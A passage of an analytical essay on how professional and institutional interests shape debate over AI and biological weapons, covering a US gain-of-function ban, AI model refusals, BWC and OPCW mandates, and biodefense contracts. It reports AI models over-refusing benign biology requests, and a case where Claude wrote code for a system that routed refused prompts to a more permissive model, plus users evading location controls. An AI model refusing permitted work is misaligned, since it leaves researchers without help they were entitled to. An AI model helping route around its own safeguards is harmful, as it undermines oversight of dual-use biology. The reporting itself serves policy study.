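| Experiments that could potentially have such an outcome | Possible after an independent review body concludes that they fall outside the ban |
| Purely computational modeling and design, including the design of new agents | Not banned, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved |
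| Making a computer-designed agent in the laboratory | Same rules as other laboratory work |

The policy therefore applies to AI only when someone takes a design into the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet, but monitoring places no restrictions on researchers. So the ban falls almost entirely on people who handle living pathogens. A computational biologist may use federal money to design a virus even if a colleague may not use it to make that virus. Life scientists' stakes therefore depend on whether they work with computers or living pathogens, and anyone studying whether stakes shape their opinions would need to separate the two groups.

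The ban was probably not fully in effect by the end of November 2026. Funding agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance. In *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, therefore expected the policy to be implemented in mid-November. Late that month, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy under future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes for researchers, and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days, which would move the date to January 16, 2027. The delay does not help the suspended laboratories, because the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

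### How well ASM's arguments hold up

ASM responded in July 2026 much as it had the year before, saying that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that closing them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. In all three statements, the society argued that the definitions are vague, that the country will be less prepared, and that the existing rules are enough if properly funded.

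The complaint about definitions has the best support, partly because people who disagree with ASM about regulation share it. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter controls since 2014, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Unlike ASM, he has nothing to gain from calling a restriction vague, and would presumably prefer one that works. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went further and said she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

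The text of the policy supports them. Whether the government bans a project or only reviews it depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome and an outcome that "could potentially" occur. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, explains that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. The new policy covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm a person, animal or plant. Scientists must judge the consequences in advance, considering biological, physical, technological, informational and even "epistemic" risks, and attest to their conclusion in writing.

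A scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous gain-of-function research, even when the result was unexpected, can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. The review body may audit a quarter of all attestations that a project raises no concern. A careful scientist would therefore avoid experiments close to what counts as dangerous, including some that the government would have approved.

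Lost preparedness is harder to assess, since nobody can identify a drug that a canceled experiment would have produced. Some people who do not run virus laboratories find the argument convincing. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) quotes Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a California hospital, as saying that ending the funding completely undermines the main defense against new infections. But the policy exempts the development of essential medical products and allows a review within 30 days in an emergency.

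The example in ASM's 2025 letter, research on tuberculosis drugs, is clearly beneficial, and few people outside NIH would have called it dangerous gain-of-function work. The letter gives no comparable example from the experiments that started the dispute, such as making bird flu spread between mammals. The tuberculosis case shows that officials included too much research, but it is little help in deciding whether they should ban the experiments they meant to target.

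The claim that existing oversight is enough has the weakest support. The government's 2024 rules were due to take effect the day after the president signed his order, so nobody knew yet how well they would work. Under the older system, funding agencies judged the risks of research they paid for and universities supervised their own staff, though both wanted the research to go ahead. The 2026 policy gives the final recommendation to a separate body whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, which addresses a reasonable worry about professional stakes. But the body also needs experts in microbiology and countermeasures, and most people with that knowledge have worked in the field they would be judging.

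In each of its statements, ASM also asks for money or warns of losing it. This fits an interest in both grants and safety, since well-equipped laboratories are safer. If ASM only wanted to avoid interference, it would have less reason to keep bringing up training budgets.

### What biologists say about AI

Neither of ASM's 2025 statements mentions AI. The public argument has mostly come from individual scientists, whose views differ a good deal.

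Kaelber, who engineers viruses with AI tools and studies how natural ones jump between species, says two colleagues, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, are too dismissive of the danger. Both are AI experts with experience designing synthetic viruses. Kaelber rejects the view that designing a virus is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do, and that even a government would need more top experts than it could gather. Many other scientists consider present precautions adequate, according to MIT Technology Review's September 2026 article *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. Their view sounds much like what ASM says about pathogen laboratories.

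Kaelber takes a position in between, arguing that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in harmful ways, but cannot invent an entirely new virus or replace the materials needed to produce one. Kaelber's main evidence is the success rate of designed proteins. In 2022 the best methods produced about one working design in a thousand, too few for one person to get far in a year. By 2025 about half worked, and a small team could make progress cheaply. This helps drug developers as much as attackers, and Kaelber expects cures to arrive before harms.

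Kaelber also recommends preparedness, arguing that the "cornerstone" of defense against AI-enabled attacks should be the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. Kaelber thinks slowing the development of frontier models or strengthening their safeguards would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. This advice would suit virologists, because it would bring money to their field without restricting their tools. It is also sensible, since a vaccine works whether an epidemic is natural or the result of an AI-enabled attack.

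Some of what skeptical biologists say about AI does not come from the earlier disputes. Defenders of gain-of-function research stressed that viruses are dangerous and that scientists must stay ahead of them. They never claimed that altering a dangerous virus was too difficult to worry about, which would have been implausible when two teams had just published how they did it. The AI skeptics stress how difficult it is to engineer a virus at all. These views are consistent, because dangerous viruses arise naturally, while a terrorist would need a great deal of help to make one. But both weigh against restricting virologists. Some virologists do favor limits, including on access to the most dangerous pathogen data.

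### Refused requests and trusted access

Virologists have been concerned with experiments, grants and journals for decades, but access to AI models is a newer stake. Since 2025, many biologists have relied on models to read papers, analyze sequences and write applications, so a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen now delays ordinary work.

The complaint on OpenAI's user forum is one of several. A scientist in Nigeria, responding to a government call for Lassa fever vaccines, asked three models for help with an established design method. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help, while the Chinese model DeepSeek gave much more. The scientist accepted the need for safeguards but asked what they achieve if a refused user can get the answer elsewhere. Lassa fever mostly affects West Africa, so a filter designed around rich countries' fears may harm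 people there more than people in California.

In *RefusalBench* (May 2026), Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic set out to measure how common refusals are, which individual complaints do not show. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, each set describing the same kind of task at three levels of biological risk: benign, borderline and dual-use. Only the risk changes within a set, so topic cannot explain a difference in refusals there. They gave 19 leading models all 141 prompts, plus 15 more that a model ought to refuse.

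On identical prompts, the strictest model refused 94.6 percent of the time and the most permissive 0.1 percent. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 control prompts. The company a model came from predicted how often it refused, but the country did not, although the sample included only one European model. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others. If the other models refused 20 prompts in 100, for example, those reached through Anthropic would refuse about 84. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 times when the researchers allowed for the small number of models.

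Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code. Brkic and colleagues conclude that most refusals came from a filter in front of the model rather than from the model weighing each case. This supports biologists who complain that nobody considers what they are asking.

Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. The researchers measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that refuses at random scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and caught no more dual-use requests, so its extra refusals fell on harmless questions. Of the 18 models compared for hedging, half tended to hedge over dual-use prompts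 and then partly help, which a count of refusals does not show.

These figures are stronger evidence than a handful of forum posts that the complaint about vague boundaries applies to AI. They are less useful for judging how much research is lost, because nobody has measured whether a refusal more often delays a biologist by an afternoon or only by the time it takes to open another program. The figures also predate Anthropic's August update, which loosened its filters.

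AI companies increasingly propose trusted access as the solution: they check who a user is and where they work, relax the filters for those they approve, and keep enough records to notice misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls such programs the only safe way to offer the company's most advanced biological capabilities and says other developers have taken similar steps.

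Trusted access would change virologists' interests as well as their daily work. Those who gain approval would have less reason to object to strict filters, because they would keep the best tools while their competitors used weaker ones. A small laboratory may find it harder than a well-known university to vouch for its staff, and a scientist in a country that the company does not serve cannot apply. Trusted access would also let a private company judge who counts as a legitimate biologist, which until now universities, funders and governments have done.

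### Five groups of researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's case for trusted access rests partly on five investigations it disclosed in September 2026. All the people involved were working scientists who had used hidden routes to reach Claude from places where the company does not offer it. The models they used were older or less capable than Fable 5.

| Subject | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
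|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Editing of research papers; computer code for the platform the scientists used | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Let the request through |
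| A catalog of animal venoms, with software to design new ones | Help with building both | Mostly did not intervene |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national program | Design work and quarterly progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

The chikungunya case looks the most worrying. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer saw Claude's refusals as a nuisance to customers and built a system that sent refused prompts to a more permissive competitor. Claude wrote much of the system's code after the developer presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

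This supports the Nigerian scientist's point that strict filters send users elsewhere. It also supports Anthropic's view that filters alone are not enough, though the company would run its own trusted program and so has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. Anthropic nevertheless disclosed some embarrassing facts, including that the operator returned and that a reseller's customer easily obtained a whole application on orthopoxviruses.

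How much danger the cases show depends on the researchers' intent, which Anthropic could not establish. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote, adding that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. The venom project explicitly aimed to produce new painkillers and antidepressants. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to describe the agents vaguely, which is suspicious but might reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

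Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat program as a reason not to rely on what scientists say, or even believe, about their work. The program employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a serious objection to any virologist's claim that people in the field know their own purposes. But the example does not help identify the next such program, because honest researchers and deceived ones would use a chatbot in the same way.

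Hiding a location is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude for any purpose. Anthropic's wider search supports this. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company chose the five published cases because they were notable, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outside virologists cannot judge how unusual the work was.

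The bird flu case revives the 2011 argument over Fouchier and Kawaoka's ferret experiments. The researcher, who was at a credible institution, planned to study how bird flu adapts to mammals and stated an interest in how the virus causes disease. Fouchier and Kawaoka had much the same purpose, and NIH funded their work. Anthropic says the researcher's project could produce both the skill and the materials for a pandemic virus, and critics said the same of the ferret experiments. Virologists who think those experiments were justified will see the researcher as a colleague who is under suspicion because of their country, while those who think the experiments were reckless will see a near miss. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude contributed little to the project, mainly clerical help from models that could not do expert biology.

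Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists doing dual-use research want American models and regularly get around the controls, and the cases support that conclusion. It does not present them as evidence that Claude is bringing an attack closer.

### The value of skill at the bench

Scientists' professional standing is also at stake. Virologists spend years learning to keep cells alive, recognize a failing culture and rescue an experiment, and this tacit knowledge is a large part of what makes them valuable. They therefore have a reason to believe that AI models cannot supply it, because a model that could would make their profession less secure as well as lower the barrier for attackers.

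Seth Donoughe argued in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He was about to leave his post as head of the AI group at SecureBio, which sells biology evaluations to AI companies, for a job at RAND. He wrote that his team often hears that an AI could never match an experienced biologist because so much expertise lies in the hands or in intuition. He argued that scientists believe this too readily, concluding from his group's studies that they tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into writing.

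Donoughe had been a research biologist for 16 years and took no pleasure in the thought of machines doing scientists' thinking, so he was not simply disparaging a rival profession. But he was staying on as an adviser to SecureBio, whose business depends on AI companies needing to know how good their models are at biology, and that need is greater if models can overtake experts. He gave no figures for the three kinds of overestimation. He also left open the main point, how much expertise is truly tacit, which he called "an important empirical question".

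In the same post, his colleague Ben Mueller reported that experts score below 15 percent on one SecureBio test of exceptionally hard biology problems. On another, which asks AI agents to carry out technical steps on a computer, biologists with doctorates averaged 24 percent and leading models matched or beat them. In one trial, a laboratory robot assembled a piece of DNA by following instructions written by an AI.

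Experts may score low because they know less than they think, or because each knows a narrow area very well and fails on questions outside it. Mueller explains that success on the hardest test often depends on insights that are unpublished or difficult to find, as bench scientists have long said. Yet the specialists who wrote the questions put those insights and the answers into words. That is good evidence for Donoughe's claim that much of what looks tacit has merely never been written down.

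It is weaker evidence about manual laboratory work. Donoughe was mainly discussing scientists' cognitive work (ideas, plans and interpretation). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of tacit knowledge also includes physical habits and how a team divides its tasks, and a written test measures neither. The robot trial comes closer to testing manual work because a machine did the handling, but it covered only one step, in a laboratory that already had the robot and people who could run it.

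Scientists' best reply is that they know where the work fails because they do it. Journals mostly publish experiments that succeeded, and models learn from what people publish. A working virologist has seen many more failures than successes and has learned, often by accident, which small departures from a protocol ruin the result. People who design tests can only ask about difficulties that someone has described. The feedback in the lab is also quick and hard to dispute, since a culture either grows or dies. A virologist's opinion about whether a procedure is difficult therefore has a better basis than anyone's opinion about the yearly chance of an attack.

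Virologists know from long experience where trained students go wrong under supervision. Few have watched an untrained person try the same procedure with a capable model that can answer questions at any hour and analyze photographs of the dish. They may be right that such a person would fail, but they would be extrapolating from their experience with supervised students. Donoughe, by contrast, has seen a great deal of what models can do on tests and much less of novices at a bench.

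Scientists with practical experience also disagree with one another. Kaelber, who works with viruses, thinks AI has lowered the skill needed to alter them. Kaelber expects the lasting obstacle to be access to materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

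## What the mandates of arms-control institutions lead them to favor

An arms-control institution can do only what its member governments authorize in writing, through treaties, conference decisions and budgets. Its stake is therefore easier to identify than that of a scientist such as a virologist, who can say more or less anything about AI. The institution gains when governments bring it a problem along with the staff and money to deal with it, and loses when they take the problem elsewhere.

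### Powers, staff and money

The BWC has never had inspectors. Daniel Feakes (2023), who heads the treaty's small secretariat, told diplomats in a briefing, *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, that this was because governments understood from the start that each country would check its own compliance. Governments created the secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), only in 2006, and it began with three professional posts (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2007).

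| Body | What it may do | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Support Unit (ISU) | Organize BWC meetings, collect governments' yearly reports, help countries join and apply the treaty | Five officers and an intern at the December 2025 meeting; members' dues and donations |
| BWC working group | Recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, by consensus | Diplomats of member states; no staff of its own |
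| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | House the ISU; keep a list of experts who can investigate an alleged biological attack | UN budget and donations |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Do research and bring diplomats and scientists together | Mostly donations |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspect chemical plants, verify the destruction of weapons, investigate alleged attacks when governments ask | About 500 staff; €82.9 million for 2026 |

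The table lists the ISU staff named in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the treaty's yearly budget, then $1.4 million, was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

The OPCW, in The Hague, is separate from the UN and enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. It matters here because toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both that convention and the BWC. Supporters of a stronger BWC also often have the OPCW in mind when they ask for verification.

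Even the OPCW is short of cash. Many governments, including some of the largest contributors, paid their 2025 dues so late that the organization had used up its reserve by October, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The reserve covers about five weeks at best, and payments at the end of that month kept the organization running. In its budget decision, OPCW (2025) counted 32 member states in arrears. The 2026 budget is about 5 percent below the €87.6 million that OPCW (2024) had planned for 2025, before allowing for inflation.

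The UN has the same problem with late payers, and in 2025 it began cutting posts across its secretariat. BWC members' dues fund the ISU's core salaries, but the ISU relies on the UN for rooms, interpreters and administration. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the ISU has also sought outside money to help African countries apply the treaty. Five governments and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the working group's August 2026 session.

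A larger mandate can burden an institution if it comes without more money. In December 2025, CBW Events (2025) reported a complaint that the working group's draft gave the six-person ISU new tasks without new funds. Richard Guthrie, an independent analyst, has written daily reports on BWC meetings under the name CBW Events since 2006.

### Two opposite predictions

These mandates suggest two ways in which an institution might serve its own interests when it talks about AI.

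An arms-control institution's first option is to say that its treaty already covers AI. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological agents and toxins intended for hostile use "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed with AI for an attack would be as illegal as one taken from nature for the same purpose. An official could stress this to keep the subject in the treaty's own meetings and assure governments that they need no new forum, which would favor a calm response to AI.

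The second is to present AI as a reason to give the institution what it lacks, such as more staff, a scientific panel or inspectors. This favors alarm, because the case for the request is stronger when the threat sounds worse.

Whether a treaty bans a weapon has no bearing on how dangerous the weapon is, so a lawyer can consistently hold that the Biological Weapons Convention bans AI-designed viruses and that such viruses are terrifying. A document therefore supports the first prediction only if it cites the ban as a reason for governments to do little. The available documents also overrepresent alarm, because an official who sees no need to act on AI is unlikely to write a paper about it.

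### The OPCW's work on AI

The closest match to the first prediction is a statement about a poisoning. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that using any toxic chemical to harm people violates the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He added in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that his organization should deal with any such case, although the BWC might also apply.

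The same reasoning would cover a toxin designed by AI. But Arias was claiming a role for the OPCW, and he did not suggest that anyone should worry less. In the same speech he said his staff were alert to the misuse of AI.

Four months earlier he had made a request that fits the second prediction. He told the member states that the OPCW could respond to the risks of new technologies, and benefit from them, only if it had the resources. His proposed budget included two new posts, one for AI, data science and knowledge management and the other for biochemistry. The members adopted the budget the next day. Two posts are a modest gain for an organization of this size, and only one of them involves AI, alongside other work.

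Arias had also appointed a temporary group of 15 experts from universities, industry and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The European Union and the United States helped pay for its work, and China hosted one of its meetings. The group heard 26 presentations during 2025 and published its findings in March 2026 as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, Arias told governments that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it.

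The experts write in measured terms that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals, and that laboratories run by software could make chemists' tacit knowledge less important, though such laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research. They propose a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of questions on chemistry platforms, to help governments recognize misuse.

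About half of their sixteen recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The experts want it to use AI to process government declarations, train inspectors in simulated plants, and answer their technical questions through a secure chatbot. They also want the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, saying it needs this expertise to "fully leverage advances in AI".

Neither prediction allows for an institution justifying new staff by arguing that AI is useful, which it can do even if no one believes an attack is more likely. This argument may even work better with governments that dislike warnings but want to look modern.

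The recommendations alone are weak evidence for or against bias, because Arias had asked the group what AI meant for the OPCW, and it would have advised the OPCW to do something whether the risk was large or small. The interest in AI is also older than the cash crisis. The Scientific Advisory Board recommended following the subject in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT.

### AI as an argument for a stronger BWC

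At the BWC, the second prediction is much more accurate. On December 7, 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the working group by video that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he then said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for international cooperation, and a way to verify compliance. The working group was negotiating over all three.

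Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the group, had made a similar argument in August. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he opened the session by citing recent reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature. He said a gap might emerge between what the technology can do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse, and that "closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters". He also mentioned the opportunities for medicine. Meyer has spent years trying to obtain an agreement, though he does not work for the UN and would gain no staff from one.

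Research institutes that work on the treaty make similar arguments. UNIDIR depends on donors who want its advice. In September, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) described a series of dialogues on scientific advice and technical tools for the BWC. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) listed AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel among the reasons to broaden the measures under discussion.

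The strongest wording comes from a body of scientists, the International Science Council. Its *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) asserts that AI and new biotechnologies have "fundamentally transformed" biosecurity. It concludes that pathogen lists and facility inspections, the traditional tools of verification, are increasingly inadequate, and proposes a broader framework. So even people who are alarmed about AI and want to strengthen the treaty do not always ask for more inspectors.

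All these requests are older than the current AI models. Governments negotiated over a verification protocol through the 1990s, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The diplomats who set up the working group in 2022 put verification and scientific review on its agenda before chatbots became a security issue. Officials would be asking for the same things anyway, so their citing AI now is weak evidence that AI has made an attack more likely. It is equally weak evidence that they are exaggerating, because any fast-moving technology is hard to deal with under a treaty that has no scientific panel.

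AI is also more prominent in the speeches than in the paperwork. When the August session opened, governments had submitted one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. Donors also support the treaty for reasons unrelated to AI. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) describes a grant of 4.5 million Canadian dollars for outreach, legal assistance and training in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific until 2029, without mentioning AI.

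Guterres and Meyer want governments to finish strengthening the treaty they already have, and do not ask for a separate one on AI. Strengthening the existing treaty would also keep the subject in Geneva. Some outsiders doubt that diplomacy can do much. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement against using AI to create biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

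### The American proposal for AI verification

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". No American president had supported verification of the treaty since the United States rejected the 2001 protocol. Russia called the idea brilliant, after years of accusing the United States of running biological laboratories in Ukraine.

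The White House published no plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on arms-control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders's blog, The Trench, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, expected a concept note or a working paper to follow. Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three discussion questions, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?"

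Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested at the event that AI could help governments fill out their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. Officials from three other departments spoke mostly about AI in medicine and defense. According to Zanders, they sidestepped questions about how to establish that an AI system was reliable enough for verification.

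In August 2026 the American delegation questioned the words "legally binding" in the working group's text on verification. Guthrie's daily reports from that session mention no American plan for an AI system.

The proposal offers a rough test of whether mandates determine opinions. People around the BWC had wanted verification for decades, and now the president of the country that had blocked it was offering it. If they simply favored whatever would strengthen the treaty, they should have welcomed the proposal.

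The nonprofit NTI welcomed President Trump's attention to the treaty and called the use of advanced technology to strengthen it, which NTI had long supported, a promising step. Many others concentrated on the technical flaws, mainly that so much of biology is dual-use that an observer often cannot tell legitimate work from a weapons program. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agreed that the flaws were real but thought that specialists were wasting a political opportunity.

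Fluegel's advice is the plainest case of strategic speech in this part of the debate. He openly recommended that supporters of the BWC look for uses of AI that would hold American attention, such as exporting American AI tools to poorer countries to help with their reports. He wrote that the treaty "cannot afford to be picky about its champions", and he wanted supporters to emphasize AI's usefulness rather than its dangers.

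The specialists who criticized the proposal seem to have put their technical judgment ahead of an obvious opportunity. The simplest explanation for their criticism is that they did not think the proposal would work. A suspicious reader could find another motive, because a government that trusted software to verify compliance might see less need for inspectors.

### The working group's last sessions

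The working group was supposed to finish in December 2025, but it closed that session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting of member states, which began three days later, could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure and ended after one of its three planned days. It did schedule three more sessions of the working group for 2026.

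The draft report would set up a mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group on compliance and verification. After the August session, the ISU calculated that delegations had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. But governments have no obligation to keep to any part unless they adopt the whole, and in August several objected in the formal meeting to paragraphs they had already accepted in private.

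Most of the hard disputes were old. Importing countries wanted the right to challenge sanctions and refusals to export biological equipment, while exporting countries wanted to keep making those decisions themselves. The United States objected to letting the European Union and other donors that are not member states pay into a trust fund. Delegates also disagreed over which decisions would require consensus. Warnings about AI may have added urgency, but they had not resolved these disputes.

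Scientists on the new advisory body would have to declare conflicts of interest. Delegates asked what should happen to someone who hid one, and whether the government that nominated the person would be at fault, but the matter remained unresolved. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, said experts take them seriously because they could lose future roles and funding over a false one. That is probably true of many experts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors often leave company ties undeclared.

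The group's last scheduled session opened on December 7, 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie had heard individual delegates wonder whether to use another forum, and he thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, was an obvious candidate. The people running the BWC process therefore have a lot to lose and good reason to use the most persuasive argument available, which in late 2026 is AI.

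### Scholars of past weapons programs

Scholars who study past weapons programs have an intellectual investment but no mandate to protect. The best known are Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Both interviewed former weapons scientists and concluded that materials and written instructions had rarely been enough.

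One of their cases is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It received written procedures for an anthrax weapon that others had already developed, yet still needed visiting specialists and years of work to produce it. Another is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, which tried and failed to kill people with biological agents before it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Vogel also examined the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. She found that it depended on skills the team had built up over years, though many commentators took it as proof that anyone could now make a virus.

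Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since extended this conclusion to AI chatbots. Vogel's cases come from an earlier debate about synthetic biology and intelligence analysis, but they could be used to make the same argument.

If AI could teach in weeks what Soviet scientists took years to learn, these books would still be good history but a poor guide to policy. The scholars who wrote them therefore have a reason to doubt that it can. They also benefit from public worry about AI, which brings their specialty readers, invitations and grants. A scholar who said that AI had made her own life's work obsolete would also get a lot of attention.

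Their defenders can reply that the cases are direct evidence, even if both authors have a professional stake in them. The cases concern people who tried to make weapons, while experiments with AI have to use harmless substitutes. Both authors also reached their conclusions about a decade before the debate over AI and biological weapons began, so a stake in that debate cannot have produced them. It could only have affected how readily the authors apply those conclusions to AI.

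The cases give the weakest support for that extension. They establish that written instructions were not enough, but none of the programs had a machine that could answer questions. The staff at Stepnogorsk had the documents and still needed people who could explain them and notice mistakes. A current AI model can do some of that, which makes it more like the visiting specialists than the documents. But it cannot do a colleague's bench work or hold a secretive organization together. It is hard to tell from interviews decades later how much of the specialists' contribution was explanation and how much was handwork.

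The OPCW's experts expect automated laboratories to reduce the need for tacit knowledge. They were writing about chemistry, where automation may be easier than with living organisms. But they also work in arms control, so not everyone in the field shares the skepticism of its best-known historians.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants to see how working scientists use AI before governments write new rules. That counts in her favor, since someone who only wanted to protect old findings would have little reason to ask for a study that might overturn them. But if the old cases turned out to be a poor guide, governments would have lost the time they spent waiting.

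## Contracts and investments of those who sell defenses against biological attack

Companies that sell defenses against biological attack publish accounts and announce contracts, so outsiders can measure their stake in dollars, which nobody can do for a virologist's freedom to work or a treaty body's mandate. The same documents can help check the common suspicion that contractors spread alarm about AI to win orders. If they do, AI should feature in what they tell investors and Congress.

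### A market with one main customer

Hardly anyone buys an anthrax vaccine or a smallpox drug privately, because human anthrax is rare and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Governments buy these medical countermeasures and store most of them in case of an attack. The American market took shape when biodefense spending grew after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 then provided $5.6 billion over ten years for such products. Emergent BioSolutions makes the only anthrax vaccines that the American stockpile has bought so far. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to US regulators, describes the government as "the only significant market" for such countermeasures.

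Sales to the US government depend on several official decisions. The Department of Homeland Security determines that an agent, such as anthrax, is a material threat to the country. The health department chooses which products to develop and buy, largely through an agency named BARDA, and keeps them in the Strategic National Stockpile. Congress sets the budget each year. Contracts often run for ten years, but the government commits only to an initial period and then decides whether to take up each further option.

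Customers also learn little from using the products. Researchers may not expose volunteers to smallpox or inhaled anthrax, so regulators can approve a countermeasure on evidence from animals. A painkiller that fails will lose its customers, but a smallpox drug may expire in a warehouse without anyone finding out how well it works. Its sales depend on what officials believe about the threat and the drug.

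Sales of Emergent's smallpox vaccine, ACAM2000, depend heavily on how much the government decides to order. In 2019 the company announced a ten-year supply contract worth up to about $2 billion, but the government has ordered much less than it would need to reach that total.

| Year | US order for ACAM2000 under the 2019 contract |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $170.0 million |
| 2020 | $176.0 million |
| 2021 | $182.2 million |
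| 2022 | None |
| 2023 | $120.0 million |
| 2024 | $99.9 million |
| 2025 | $56.0 million |

The orders total about $804 million over seven years. They fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, as warnings about AI and biological weapons were becoming common, so orders for this product provide no evidence that the warnings have enriched the contractors. But orders also depend on budgets, competition and how soon old doses expire, and the government has been buying a rival vaccine, JYNNEOS.

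Emergent warns investors that if the threat of terrorism declined, the public might see less danger, which could limit the prices or purchases of its products. In 2025 it won US contract awards and options worth about $254 million for seven countermeasures. It also sells Narcan, a nasal spray for opioid overdoses, so it could survive a fall in biodefense spending better than some of its competitors.

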